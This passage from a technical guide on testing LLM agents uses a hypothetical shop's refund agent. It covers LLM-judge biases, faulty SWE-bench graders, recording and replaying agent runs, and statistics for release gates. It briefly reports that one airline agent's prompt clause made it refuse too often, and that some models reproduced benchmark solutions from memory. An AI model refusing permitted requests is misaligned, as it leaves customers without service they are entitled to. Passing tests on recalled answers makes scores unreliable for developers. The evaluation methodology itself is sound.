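*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest comparison of judges so far. The researchers tested 21 models from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments of answers from three benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons between two answers, with verdicts from human experts. JudgeBench supplied 350 items with objectively correct verdicts, and RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The researchers measured the models' agreement with the labels on all three benchmarks. They also repeated judgments three to five times for most models, and swapped the order of the two answers to see whether the verdict changed.

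On MT-Bench, raw agreement between the judges and the experts ranged from 79% to 85%, but kappa only from 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap, which was 34 to 41 percentage points for each judge, to chance agreement, but that is probably only part of the explanation. With chance agreement of one-third, the figure they assume for this benchmark, raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the gap may come from how the judges handled ties, because Norman and colleagues left ties out of the raw agreement but seem to have kept them when calculating kappa. The low kappas still show that the judges often differed from the experts.

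A judge's rank on one benchmark poorly predicted its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, where kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, though Gemini 3.1 Pro came first or second on all three benchmarks. A public ranking can help the shop choose which judges to try, but the shop still needs to compare those judges with its own staff on its own runs.

Repeating a judgment doesn't reveal a consistent bias. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability, 0.992 where 1 is perfect, but it chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder position bias. The judges showed almost no preference for longer answers, a bias that earlier studies had found to be a serious problem. Correlations between length and verdict were about 0.01 or less.

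Position bias matters when a team shows a judge the baseline's and candidate's replies side by side. If the candidate always comes second, a biased judge could overrate or underrate it. The team can run each comparison in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie. Norman and colleagues recommend swapping positions, repeating judgments at least three times, reporting kappa, and testing on at least two kinds of benchmark before relying on a judge. Their results come from English text under a single set of instructions, with the models' reasoning switched off or restricted where possible. None of the benchmarks required judges to read agent traces, so error rates may be quite different on traces.

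A judge that is repeatable and free of position bias can still miss important changes in content. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven judges with pairs of texts that differed by a small edit. Some edits changed only the style, which shouldn't affect a verdict, and others changed the content. The judges scored 0.945 for holding steady when only the style changed, but only 0.319 for responding when the content changed. They often detected when a claim became broader but largely missed it when a claim became more definite. In the shop, such a judge could miss a change from "you may get a refund" to "you will get a refund". The shop can test for this by changing one important word or number in each of several good replies and counting how often the judge detects the change.

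### Tests that reject correct solutions

Careful review can miss faults in graders, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test for coding agents. Each of its 500 tasks gives an agent a reported problem from an open-source project. The agent changes the code, and the project's own tests, which the agent doesn't see, determine whether the change is correct. Three developers had reviewed each task to remove unfair ones.

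OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. One set of tests imported a function, `get_annotation`, that the task never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior the task didn't specify. One mathematical task described a single bug, but its tests also covered two others that the original developer had fixed at the same time.

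OpenAI chose the tasks because a model struggled with them, so the rate for the whole set is lower. Even if all the other tasks were sound, the faulty ones would make up about 16% of the 500. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations on the benchmark, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10% on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. By September 2026 the page labelled the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI also instructs models not to modify the tests, because a model that sensibly renamed a function throughout the code would otherwise fail the original tests, which use the old name.

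Some models passed unfair tests because they had seen the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of certain tasks or their solutions from memory. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't clearly request, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes. The shop's private tasks carry less of this risk, but developers can produce a similar effect if they keep adjusting a prompt until it passes a fixed set of tasks. Hiding some tasks from the developers is a simple precaution.

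OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then found that it had the same problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. An automated pipeline with a final human check flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks, and a separate group of engineers flagged 249. Some tests were too weak rather than too strict and let incomplete solutions pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of tasks according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the pipeline, which suggests that automated review misses some weak tests. A reader who commented on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, separately audited the whole set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

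Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published ranking come with an audit trail that lists the hidden requirements in the tests, the results of audits and checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. A company could use a shorter version for its private test set, with a note beside each task on what its grader assumes. Someone also has to read the traces. Anthropic doesn't take a score at face value until a person has examined the evaluation and read some of the runs, because the score alone doesn't show whether the agent made a mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution. Reading a few passed runs can also reveal tests that are too weak.

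### When a test set is sufficient

Even if every task and grader is sound, the test set may leave out the situation in which the next release fails. Conventional software has several measures of test thoroughness. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests run, and a mutation score is the share of planted faults that they detect. Huo and colleagues report that agent testing has no widely accepted equivalent. A test set could run every line of the refund agent's controlling code without testing most of the policy in its prompt.

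In practice, teams use their own judgement. According to Huo and colleagues, they collect edge cases, sample traces, group similar user requests and set an acceptable rate of failure. The paper suggests measuring coverage of behaviour instead of code, for example which patterns of tool use, kinds of input, memory states and side effects the tests have exercised. With such a measure, the shop could see that it had never tested a gift-card refund, but not when to stop adding tasks. Four kinds of discount, three payment methods, five reasons for a return and two sides of the deadline already make 120 combinations, before any variation in how customers write. Because an agent's behaviour varies, the shop would also need to run each combination more than once to learn how the agent handles it. The shop therefore has to choose what to test, and it makes sense to do so by how often a situation arises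 and how much a mistake would cost.

The mutation score may be easier to adapt. The shop could delete one sentence of the prompt at a time, run the test set on each altered version, and see whether the score falls. If the set contained only full-price orders, deleting the sentence about the amount paid would probably make no difference, because the list price and the amount paid would be the same. Adding the discounted scarf would expose the fault. If deleting a sentence changes no score, the sentence is either unnecessary or untested, and the team has to work out which. Testing 30 sentences on 50 tasks takes 1,500 runs even without repetition, so the team might try the method only on sentences that concern money or safety.

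## Turning recorded failures into repeatable tests

Suppose a fault makes the refund agent overpay in one run out of 50. A developer who sends the agent the same customer message ten more times has an 18% chance of seeing the fault at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18). Ten correct runs after a prompt change are therefore weak evidence that the change fixed the fault, because there was an 82% chance of getting them without it. With a recording of the failed run, the developer can replay the events that led to the overpayment instead of waiting for them to recur, but replay can test only some kinds of fix.

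### Why a failed run is hard to repeat

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) lists the places where variation enters an agent. The model samples its words at random, and the provider's servers add small numerical differences. The retrieved documents and memory in the model's input may also differ, and the tools may return different results. Fixing the random seed controls only the sampling. In the shop, the failure itself also changes the data a second run starts from, because the order lookup reports the scarf as refunded once the agent has paid the wrong refund.

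Even at temperature zero, rounding and server load can change a model's output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. On a computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number in each batch affects the order of addition, so the model's scores for possible next words can shift with the load. A post with the same title on OpenAI's developer forum summarises the lab's test, in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers with standard software and a single answer with software that keeps the order fixed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option for teams that run open-weight models on their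 own machines, but teams that use a provider's hosted model can't install it.

How often a failure recurs depends on the task. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failed runs by three multi-agent systems on web tasks and ran each task three more times at temperature zero. The same failure recurred in 68% of the reruns, and in all three reruns for 41% of the cases. The systems nearly always failed these hard tasks, so the rates are probably much lower for an agent that usually succeeds. The researchers also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. A rerun could also pass for the wrong reason. In one rerun, a system was asked how often Chicago had snow on New Year's Eve over ten years. It gave the accepted answer of 30%, but its output included a statement that the answer was based on general historical patterns.

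Some parts of a run repeat more consistently than others. Yagubyan (2026, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*) ran six older models ten times on each of 19 tasks, with simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments passed to them scored 0.69. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Yagubyan concludes that tests should check tool calls rather than wording. The differences in arguments were mostly harmless, but a wrong refund amount would not be, so the shop has to check at least that argument.

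### Recording a run and replaying it

Instead of repeating a run, a developer can store what happened in it. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that does this by recording an agent at its boundaries, the points where a rerun could take a different course: model calls, tool calls, and routing decisions, in which the controlling code chooses the next step. A developer marks each boundary with a one-line annotation. Each time the agent reaches one, Chronicle saves the input, the output, and details such as the model version and sampling settings. It labels each record by name and count, so the first two calls to a model become agent[1] and agent[2]. Recording adds about 23 microseconds per call, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply.

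In a full replay, Chronicle returns the stored output at every boundary, so the run follows its original course without contacting the model or the payment service. Only the ordinary code between the boundaries executes, and the replay can still catch bugs in it. If a developer breaks the part that passes the amount from the model's request to the refund tool, the replay will show a wrong amount reaching the tool.

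Docker's cagent, a tool for running agents, has a similar feature. It saves the traffic between an agent and its model provider in a file called a cassette, which a team can store next to its test code (Docker, *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent*, 2026). In their conference talk *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It*, Chawla and Koul (2026) argue against recording at the network level, because tools and document searches that run inside the agent's own program never send anything over the network.

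A replay also needs a rule for deciding whether a stored output still fits. Chronicle counts model calls, so if the new code makes three and the record contains two, the replay stops with an error. This check can miss changes in the order of calls or in the text sent to the model. SymTrace, a replay system built by Luan and colleagues, compares the content and position of each request with the record and stops at any mismatch. Content checks have to ignore meaningless differences. For example, Docker's tool standardises the random identifiers that OpenAI attaches to tool calls, which would otherwise prevent every match.

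### Running one step live

Full replay can't test a fix inside a tool, because the tool never runs. Chronicle's main contribution is *cut-point replay*, in which the developer runs chosen steps live with new code and takes the rest from the record.

Chawla and Koul's main example is an agent that trades shares. A customer asks it to sell about $1,000 of Acme stock at $190 a share, which is about five shares. The model instead puts 1,000 in the quantity field, and the agent sells 1,000 shares for $190,000. In the talk's version, the broker's system returns a success code in 30 milliseconds, and no alert goes off.

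The developer then adds a guard to the order tool that blocks any order above a set value. To test it, the developer replays the recorded run as follows:

| Step | Recorded run | Test |
|---|---|---|
| agent[1] | The model requests a sale of 1,000 shares | Chronicle returns the stored request |
| place_order[1] | The tool sells 1,000 shares | The tool runs live with the new guard |
| agent[2] | The model writes a reply to the customer | The step runs live |

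The test passes if the tool blocks the order. It fails on the old code, which sells the shares, and passes once the guard is in place. The test replays the mistaken request on every run, so the developer doesn't have to wait for the model to repeat its error. The live tool should be connected to a simulated broker so that a failed test doesn't place a real order.

The shop could use the same method for its refund tool. It would keep the recorded $40 refund request, add a check that compares the requested amount with what the customer paid, and test whether the check rejects the request.

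### Six incidents and 192 altered guards

Chawla and Koul built six incidents of this kind: the trade, a refund whose amount came from the order number, a payment in the wrong currency, an email to too many people, a payout to a substituted account and the deletion of a production file. On all six, the cut-point test failed the unguarded tool and passed both the guarded tool and a harmless edit. For comparison, they also ran tests that replaced every step with its stored output. Those tests failed all three versions every time, because they returned the recorded unsafe result whether or not the code had a guard.

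The researchers then made 192 small changes to the guarded tools, such as replacing > with ≥ or altering a constant. Each altered version is called a mutant, and a test catches it by giving a different verdict than it gives on the correct code. The cut-point tests caught 51 mutants and the fully stubbed tests caught none. Of the 141 that the cut-point tests missed, 110 behaved like the correct code on the recorded input, so no test using only that input could have caught them. The other 31 still blocked the action and changed only details that the test deliberately ignored, such as a status label. The cut-point tests therefore caught 62% of the 82 mutants that changed behaviour on the recorded input.

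No surviving mutant let the recorded unsafe action through, but this follows from how the test works. The test sends the recorded order to the tool and checks that the tool blocks it, so any mutant that allowed the order would fail the test and count as caught. A surviving mutant could still allow other unsafe orders. Suppose the guard blocks orders above $10,000 and a mutant raises the limit to $100,000. Both versions block the recorded $190,000 order, so the test passes, but the mutant would allow a mistaken sale of $50,000.

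The fully stubbed tests are also a weak baseline, since a test that never runs a tool can't detect a change in it. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, guards and checks together, and each incident has only three steps, with no loops or retries. Simple code stood in for the model throughout. Chronicle replayed the runs identically 20 times, which shows that its storage and lookup work but not how well it would handle a real agent. Chronicle also can't yet record parallel tool calls.

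### What a recording can miss

A stored input and output are enough for a repeatable test only if the output depends on nothing else. Suppose the refund tool checks the return deadline against today's date, and the shop runs the tool live in a test made from a December recording. In February the tool will reject the $40 refund because the return is late, so the test will pass even if someone has removed the check on the amount. The shop can prevent this by marking the clock read as a boundary, so that the replay supplies the original date.

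Hidden state of this kind can be hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a model. Copies restored from the same snapshot with the same random seed always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls failed, and saving it removed every difference. The final scores were identical throughout, so checking only the outcome would have missed the problem. Because replays can agree with each other and still differ from the original run, a team should compare each replay with the original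 step by step.

However, not every mismatch matters. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone and web apps. They required the same printed output, database changes and test results as in the original runs. Only 42 runs met that standard, but 68 did when they reset the random-number generator before each step. Ignoring the printed output raised the count from 42 to 66 without the resets and from 68 to 70 with them. Most of the gap came from text about when login tokens expired. The shop could reasonably ignore such text but still require the payment record to match exactly.

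Recordings also contain personal data, since they copy customers' messages, the agent's state and the arguments of every tool call. Chronicle removes sensitive values before saving anything but keeps the structure the tests need. Docker says its cassettes are safe to store with code because it strips the headers that carry passwords and keys. But a customer's name and address would be in the body of the request, so the shop would have to remove them itself.

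### Why old outputs cannot test a new model

In the trading test, agent[1] always requests 1,000 shares because Chronicle returns the old model's request. Like any test with a mock model, this one checks whether the guard stops a known mistake, not whether a new model or prompt would lead to it. Docker suggests recording one session with an expensive model, then running a hundred versions of the agent's configuration against it at no cost. These runs can reveal broken code but not the effect of a new instruction, because the model's replies are already stored. Docker advises recording again when the instructions change significantly.

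A team might instead run the new model live and supply the recorded tool results. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes this for agents that investigate incidents, and compares the two models' conclusions at each step. This method works only while the new model requests the same information as the old one, because the record has no results for other requests.

A new model may quickly diverge from a recorded run. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) copied a coding agent's runs 30% of the way through and continued each copy with a different model. The next action differed from the original run in 74–77% of these copies, compared with 35% for the smaller model and 6% for the larger when the same model continued. Gonuguntla also tried to predict the result of each switch from the new model's earlier run on the same task, but the method missed all three successes and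 predicted two that did not occur. Both models were small and solved at most 3% of the tasks, so the evidence about outcomes is limited, but the early divergence is a good reason not to rely on recorded tool results for a long run.

To test the restored sentence in the refund prompt, the shop has to run the real model repeatedly, on either a single request or a whole task, and compare the versions statistically.

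### Recorded replies and invented ones

The structural tests that Kohl and colleagues describe also replace the model, but with replies that developers write. A test can switch from these to the real model partway through. In one test of an assistant for BMW drivers, prepared replies take the conversation through a diagnosis of the car. The real model then answers a customer who wants winter tyres, and the test checks that the agent looks up appointments and books one. Kohl and colleagues warn that a team learns little about how interacting parts work together if a test replaces all of them. They report faster diagnosis of faults, but didn't compare teams with and without the method.

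Recorded replies include real mistakes that a developer might not have imagined. Invented replies can cover situations that haven't happened yet. A team can use both by keeping the recorded trade as one test and copying it with different quantities. With a limit of $10,000 and a price of $190 a share, an order for 52 shares should go through and one for 53 should not. The 53-share test would catch the mutant that raised the limit to $100,000, without calling the model.

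## Deciding whether a new version is worse when results vary

After restoring the deleted sentence to the refund prompt, the shop runs the new version 20 times on returns of discounted orders, and 18 runs (90%) succeed. The shop's gate requires 85%, so the new version appears to pass. But an agent that gets only 80% of such refunds right in the long run would still get at least 18 out of 20 right in about one test in five.

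### What 18 successes in 20 runs show

A confidence interval is the range of long-run success rates that fit a result reasonably well. Bhardwaj calculates it with Wilson's formula:

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p̂* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 18 successes in 20 runs, the interval is about 70% to 97%. A simpler textbook formula, *p̂* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), would put the upper end at 103%, so Wilson's is better for small samples.

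A gate based on this interval passes the candidate if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, and fails it if the whole interval is below. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, as it is here, because the required 85% lies between 70% and 97%. No candidate could pass this gate in 20 runs, because even 20 successes would put the lower end of the interval at only 84%. To pass a candidate, the shop would need at least 22 runs, all successful. With 13 or fewer successes in 20 runs, the candidate would fail. A candidate that kept succeeding 90% of the time would still be inconclusive after 100 runs and would just pass after 200.

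Bhardwaj's gate sends inconclusive results to a person. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release pipeline that can similarly promote a version, hold it or roll back. Without a third verdict besides pass and fail, a team has to treat weak evidence as one or the other.

### Two kinds of mistake

The shop also wants to know whether the candidate is worse than the baseline, regardless of the minimum rate it has set. A comparison can raise a false alarm, which blocks a candidate that is no worse, or miss a regression, which lets through one that is worse. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) points out that a missed regression reaches production, while a false alarm only adds to the cost of testing. For the shop, a false alarm can also delay a useful fix.

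The team also has to set a tolerated loss, the largest fall in the success rate it will accept. It might accept a few points on the tone of messages but almost nothing on refund amounts. Suppose the tolerated loss is 10 points, and the team calculates a confidence interval for the baseline's success rate minus the candidate's. An interval from −4 to 6 points is a pass, because even the upper end is tolerable. An interval from 3 to 17 is a failure, because the candidate is worse and the loss may exceed 10 points. An interval from −5 to 15 is inconclusive, because the candidate could be better or much worse.

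Many teams would wrongly pass that last candidate because the test "found no significant difference". *Stateful CARS* (2026), which tests a safeguard for agents that must follow a policy, avoids this mistake. It set a tolerated loss of 10 points in advance and compared six variants with their baselines on the same 15 tasks. For four variants, the intervals were simply too wide to establish that the loss was within this limit, and the paper calls this a lack of evidence rather than evidence of harm. Two variants of one configuration moved the score by 13 points in opposite directions.

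### How many runs a comparison takes

The team can work out the number of runs before it starts. Bhardwaj gives this formula for each version:

*n* = (*z*₁₋α + *z*₁₋β)² × [*p*_b(1 − *p*_b) + *p*_c(1 − *p*_c)] / δ²

The baseline's and candidate's true success rates are *p*_b and *p*_c, and δ is the fall to detect. The false-alarm rate is α and the rate of missed regressions is β, so the power, or the chance of detecting a fall of that size, is 1 − β. To detect a fall from 90% to 80% with 5% false alarms and 90% power, the two *z* values are 1.645 and 1.282, and their sum squared is about 8.56. The variance terms *p*_b(1 − *p*_b) and *p*_c(1 − *p*_c) are 0.09 and 0.16, which add to 0.25. Multiplying 8.56 by 0.25 and dividing by δ², which is 0.01, gives about 214.1, so each version needs 215 runs.

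If the shop already knew that the baseline's rate was exactly 90%, perhaps from many thousands of graded runs, about 100 runs of the candidate would be enough, because only one of the two rates would contain random error. Bhardwaj uses a figure of about 100 when estimating costs, although the formula for two measured versions gives more than twice that. Smaller falls need far more runs:

| Candidate's true rate (baseline 90%) | Candidate runs if the baseline's rate is known | Runs per version if both are measured |
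|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | 65 |
| 80% | 102 | 215 |
| 85% | 362 | 746 |
| 88% | 2,070 | 4,188 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends 20 to 50 runs for regression tests, intended for comparing the actions an agent takes at each step. That comparison may reveal a change in fewer runs than comparing success rates. With 50 runs of each version, a comparison of success rates would detect a fall from 90% to 80% only about 40% of the time, and with 20 runs, about 23%. Fifty runs are enough to detect a fall reliably only if the success rate drops from 90% to about two-thirds.

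Bhardwaj's rule for comparing versions fails a candidate only if the difference is statistically significant and the observed fall is at least δ. The second condition reduces the test's power. If δ is 10 points and the true fall is exactly 10 points, the observed fall is smaller than δ about half the time, so the rule blocks the candidate in about 50% of tests instead of the stated 90%. Most of the other tests are inconclusive. A team that wants 90% power to detect a 10-point fall should drop the second condition or set its threshold well below 10 points.

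### What the runs cost

One overall comparison of two versions, at 215 runs each, takes 430 runs. The average run in Bhardwaj's experiments cost about 3 cents, and at that price the comparison would cost about $13. Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, which would raise the total to between $2,150 and $6,450. A team that wanted the same statistical power separately for each of 50 situations would need 21,500 runs, which could cost more than $100,000 if the runs were complex.

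Evaluation can therefore cost more than running the agent. *5 Agent CI/CD Evaluation Best Practices* (Gavish, 2025) mentions a team whose evaluations came to cost ten times as much as running its agent. Gavish's company, Monte Carlo, tries to spend no more on evaluation than on running the agent.

The shop can save money by reusing the baseline's results for the next candidate, but the comparison is valid only if nothing else has changed. If the model's provider changed something between the two sets of runs, the shop would blame its new prompt for the effects of that change. To guard against this, the shop can alternate some baseline and candidate runs on the same day.

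### Comparing versions on the same tasks

Because some tasks are much harder than others, a comparison is more sensitive if both versions attempt the same ones. Suppose each version attempts the same 100 tasks once. Both succeed on 78 and both fail on 8. Only the baseline succeeds on 12, and only the candidate succeeds on 2. In total, the baseline succeeds on 90 tasks and the candidate on 80.

McNemar's test ignores the 86 tasks on which the versions agree. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains that it checks whether the disagreements split between the two versions as fair coin tosses would. Fourteen tosses of a fair coin give two or fewer heads only 0.6% of the time. This is the p-value, the chance of a result at least this bad for the candidate if the versions were equally good. Comparing 90 out of 100 with 80 out of 100 without pairing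 the tasks would give a p-value of about 2.4%.

The test treats each outcome as fixed and doesn't measure how much a second run would differ. This is a weakness for evaluating agents, as *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) acknowledges in its own results. An agent's scores can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in its first run and 0.10 in its third.

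Single runs can also exaggerate a regression. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) describes a planted defect that seemed to cut an airline agent's success rate by 43 points on the seven tasks it affected. When the researchers ran each task three more times, the defective agent still failed every time, but the baseline succeeded in only 3 of 21 runs, all on one task, so the measured fall shrank to 14 points. Another defect in the same study improved the agent on the 13 tasks it affected, because it removed a clause that had made the baseline refuse too often. As with Commey's prompt edits, a total would hide such opposite effects.

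Even the score on a whole benchmark varies from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, controlling code and temperature ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove this gap. A reported improvement of two or three points from one run per task may therefore be due to chance.

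### Repeated runs of one task

Running each task several times helps, but 20 runs of one task give less information than 20 runs of different tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates the variation between tasks, some of which are harder, from the variation between runs of the same task. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between tasks. If each task runs *m* times, a standard approximation for the effective number of independent runs is the total number of runs divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

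Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the shop runs ten tasks 20 times each. Those 200 runs give about as much information on future customers' requests as 19 runs of separate tasks (200 / 10.5). If the shop runs 100 tasks twice each, the 200 runs are equivalent to about 133 such runs. For the same reason, the 90 paired runs in *Stateful CARS* don't count as 90 independent results. The paper averages the runs of each of its 15 tasks and treats the tasks as the units of analysis.

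Repeats are more useful if the shop only wants to know whether the candidate does worse on those ten tasks, because the differences in difficulty then cancel out and every run adds information. Repeats also show which tasks are unstable. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test points. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16, where further runs would help most.

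*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) shows how to combine pairing with repeats. The study ran each task three times with extra checks on the agent's actions and three times without. For each task, it subtracted the number of successes in one condition from the number in the other, then added up the differences. If the checks had no effect, each task's result would be equally likely to favour either condition. The study therefore randomly kept or reversed the sign of each difference, repeated this 20,000 times, and counted how often the total was at least as large as the real one. This method keeps all the runs of a task together and needs no assumption about how strongly they depend on each other.

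### Testing many measures

A gate with many checks will raise false alarms even if each check is sound. With 20 independent checks and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 50 checks, a gate that blocked on any single failure would stop about 92% of good releases.

Holm's correction limits the chance of any false alarm across a set of tests to 5%. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose four measures have p-values of 0.010, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.400. The first is below 0.0125 and counts as a regression. The second is above 0.0167, so the procedure stops there. Without the correction, the first three would have counted. *When Evaluators of AI Agents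 Disagree* applied the correction to eight tests and found no significant effects.

The correction makes regressions harder to detect. With 50 tests, the strictest comparison uses a significance threshold of 0.1% instead of 5%, so detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes 478 runs of each version instead of 215. The shop would do better to choose a few measures that can block a release, such as the refund amount and compliance with the policy, and use the rest to decide which traces to read.

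### Stopping a test early

If the first ten runs of a candidate all fail, paying for another 205 makes no sense. But a team can't just check the results as they come in and stop when they look convincing. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) notes that a test designed for a fixed number of runs is no longer valid if the data determine when it stops. Each extra look adds another chance of a false alarm, so with five evenly spaced looks, the false-alarm rate of an ordinary 5% test rises to about 14%.

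Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test allows a check after every run. The shop first names two rates to tell apart, here an acceptable 90% and a regressed 80%. It keeps the same error rates as before, 5% for false alarms and 10% for missed regressions. The test then works as follows:

1. The score starts at zero.
2. Each success subtracts 0.118 from the score, and each failure adds 0.693.
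3. If the score falls to −2.25 or below, the candidate passes. If it rises to 2.89 or above, the candidate fails. Otherwise the shop runs the agent again.

A success is 0.8/0.9 times as likely from the regressed agent as from the acceptable one, so its step is the natural logarithm of that ratio, −0.118. A failure is twice as likely (0.2/0.1), so its step is ln 2, or 0.693. The two limits, ln(0.10/0.95) and ln(0.90/0.05), come from the error rates.

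After 18 successes and 2 failures the score is −0.73, so the test continues. Twenty successes in a row would pass the candidate, and five failures in a row would block it. If the agent's true success rate is 90% or 80%, the test needs about 54 runs on average, roughly half the 102 that a fixed-size test against a known baseline needs. Bhardwaj gives 34 for the regressed agent, but the paper's formula yields 54. The test takes longest when the true rate is between 80% and 90%, averaging about 80 runs at 85%. Some tests will take much longer than that.

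The shop therefore needs a maximum number of runs, and a test that reaches it without a verdict is inconclusive. Bhardwaj recommends 30 runs for routine tests that look for falls of 15 percentage points or more. But detecting a fall from 90% to 75% takes 26 to 28 runs on average, so many tests would reach the maximum without a verdict.

Stopping early also makes the order of the tasks important, because a bad candidate may pass on easy tasks before it reaches the hard ones. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) therefore requires a random order, and it also requires that the model not change during the test. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) finds that the savings from fewer runs often outweigh the extra computation for repeated checks.

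### What a retry does to a gate

Developers often rerun a failed test to check whether the failure was a fluke. Suppose a bad candidate fails the gate 60% of the time. If the team allows one retry and accepts a pass on either attempt, the candidate is blocked only if it fails twice, which happens 36% of the time when attempts are independent. The retry therefore raises its chance of passing from 40% to 64%. The table also assumes independent attempts and includes a good candidate that fails by chance 5% of the time.

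| Rule | Good candidate blocked | Bad candidate passes |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% | 40% |
| One retry after a failure | 0.25% | 64% |
| Two retries after failures | 0.01% | 78% |
| Majority of three attempts | 0.7% | 35% |

Retrying nearly eliminates false alarms but lets through far more bad releases, because the rule reruns only failures. Taking the majority of three attempts reduces both kinds of error because it also checks whether a pass was lucky, but it always requires at least two full attempts. Combining all the runs into one larger sample would use the evidence even better.

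Monte Carlo's gate, as Gavish describes it, includes such a retry. The company's agent investigates faults in customers' data, and LLM judges score its output from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 is a hard failure, and a score between 0.5 and 0.8 is a soft failure. The team can merge a change despite a soft failure, but more than two soft failures, or soft failures in a third of all tests, count as a hard failure. The pipeline then runs the tests again and accepts the change if they pass.

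The retry exists because about one test in ten goes wrong because of the judge, even though the agent's output is fine. If such errors were independent soft failures, a good agent taking 20 tests would exceed the limit of two about a third of the time. But a second attempt can also hide a real fault that occurs only in some runs. When a team suspects the judge, it should keep the agent's original result and have the saved output graded again, ideally by a person. A rerun is reasonable if the test never finished, for example because the simulated payment service crashed.

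### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent with a high average success rate can still often fail at least once when it repeats a task. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, pass@8 is almost 100% and pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Pass@k suits a coding agent when a reliable test can identify a correct solution, because one is enough. The shop needs pass^k for refunds because every attempt reaches a customer.

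Attempts at real tasks rarely behave like independent trials with one shared success rate. One agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study solved 34.4% of tasks on a single try. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, the agent's pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 only 0.5%. They were actually 52.9% and 15.5%, because the agent nearly always solved some tasks and never solved others. A team should therefore measure pass^k from repeated runs of each task. If *c* of a task's *n* runs succeed, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* runs. For example, five successes in six runs give a pass^4 of 5/15, or one-third.

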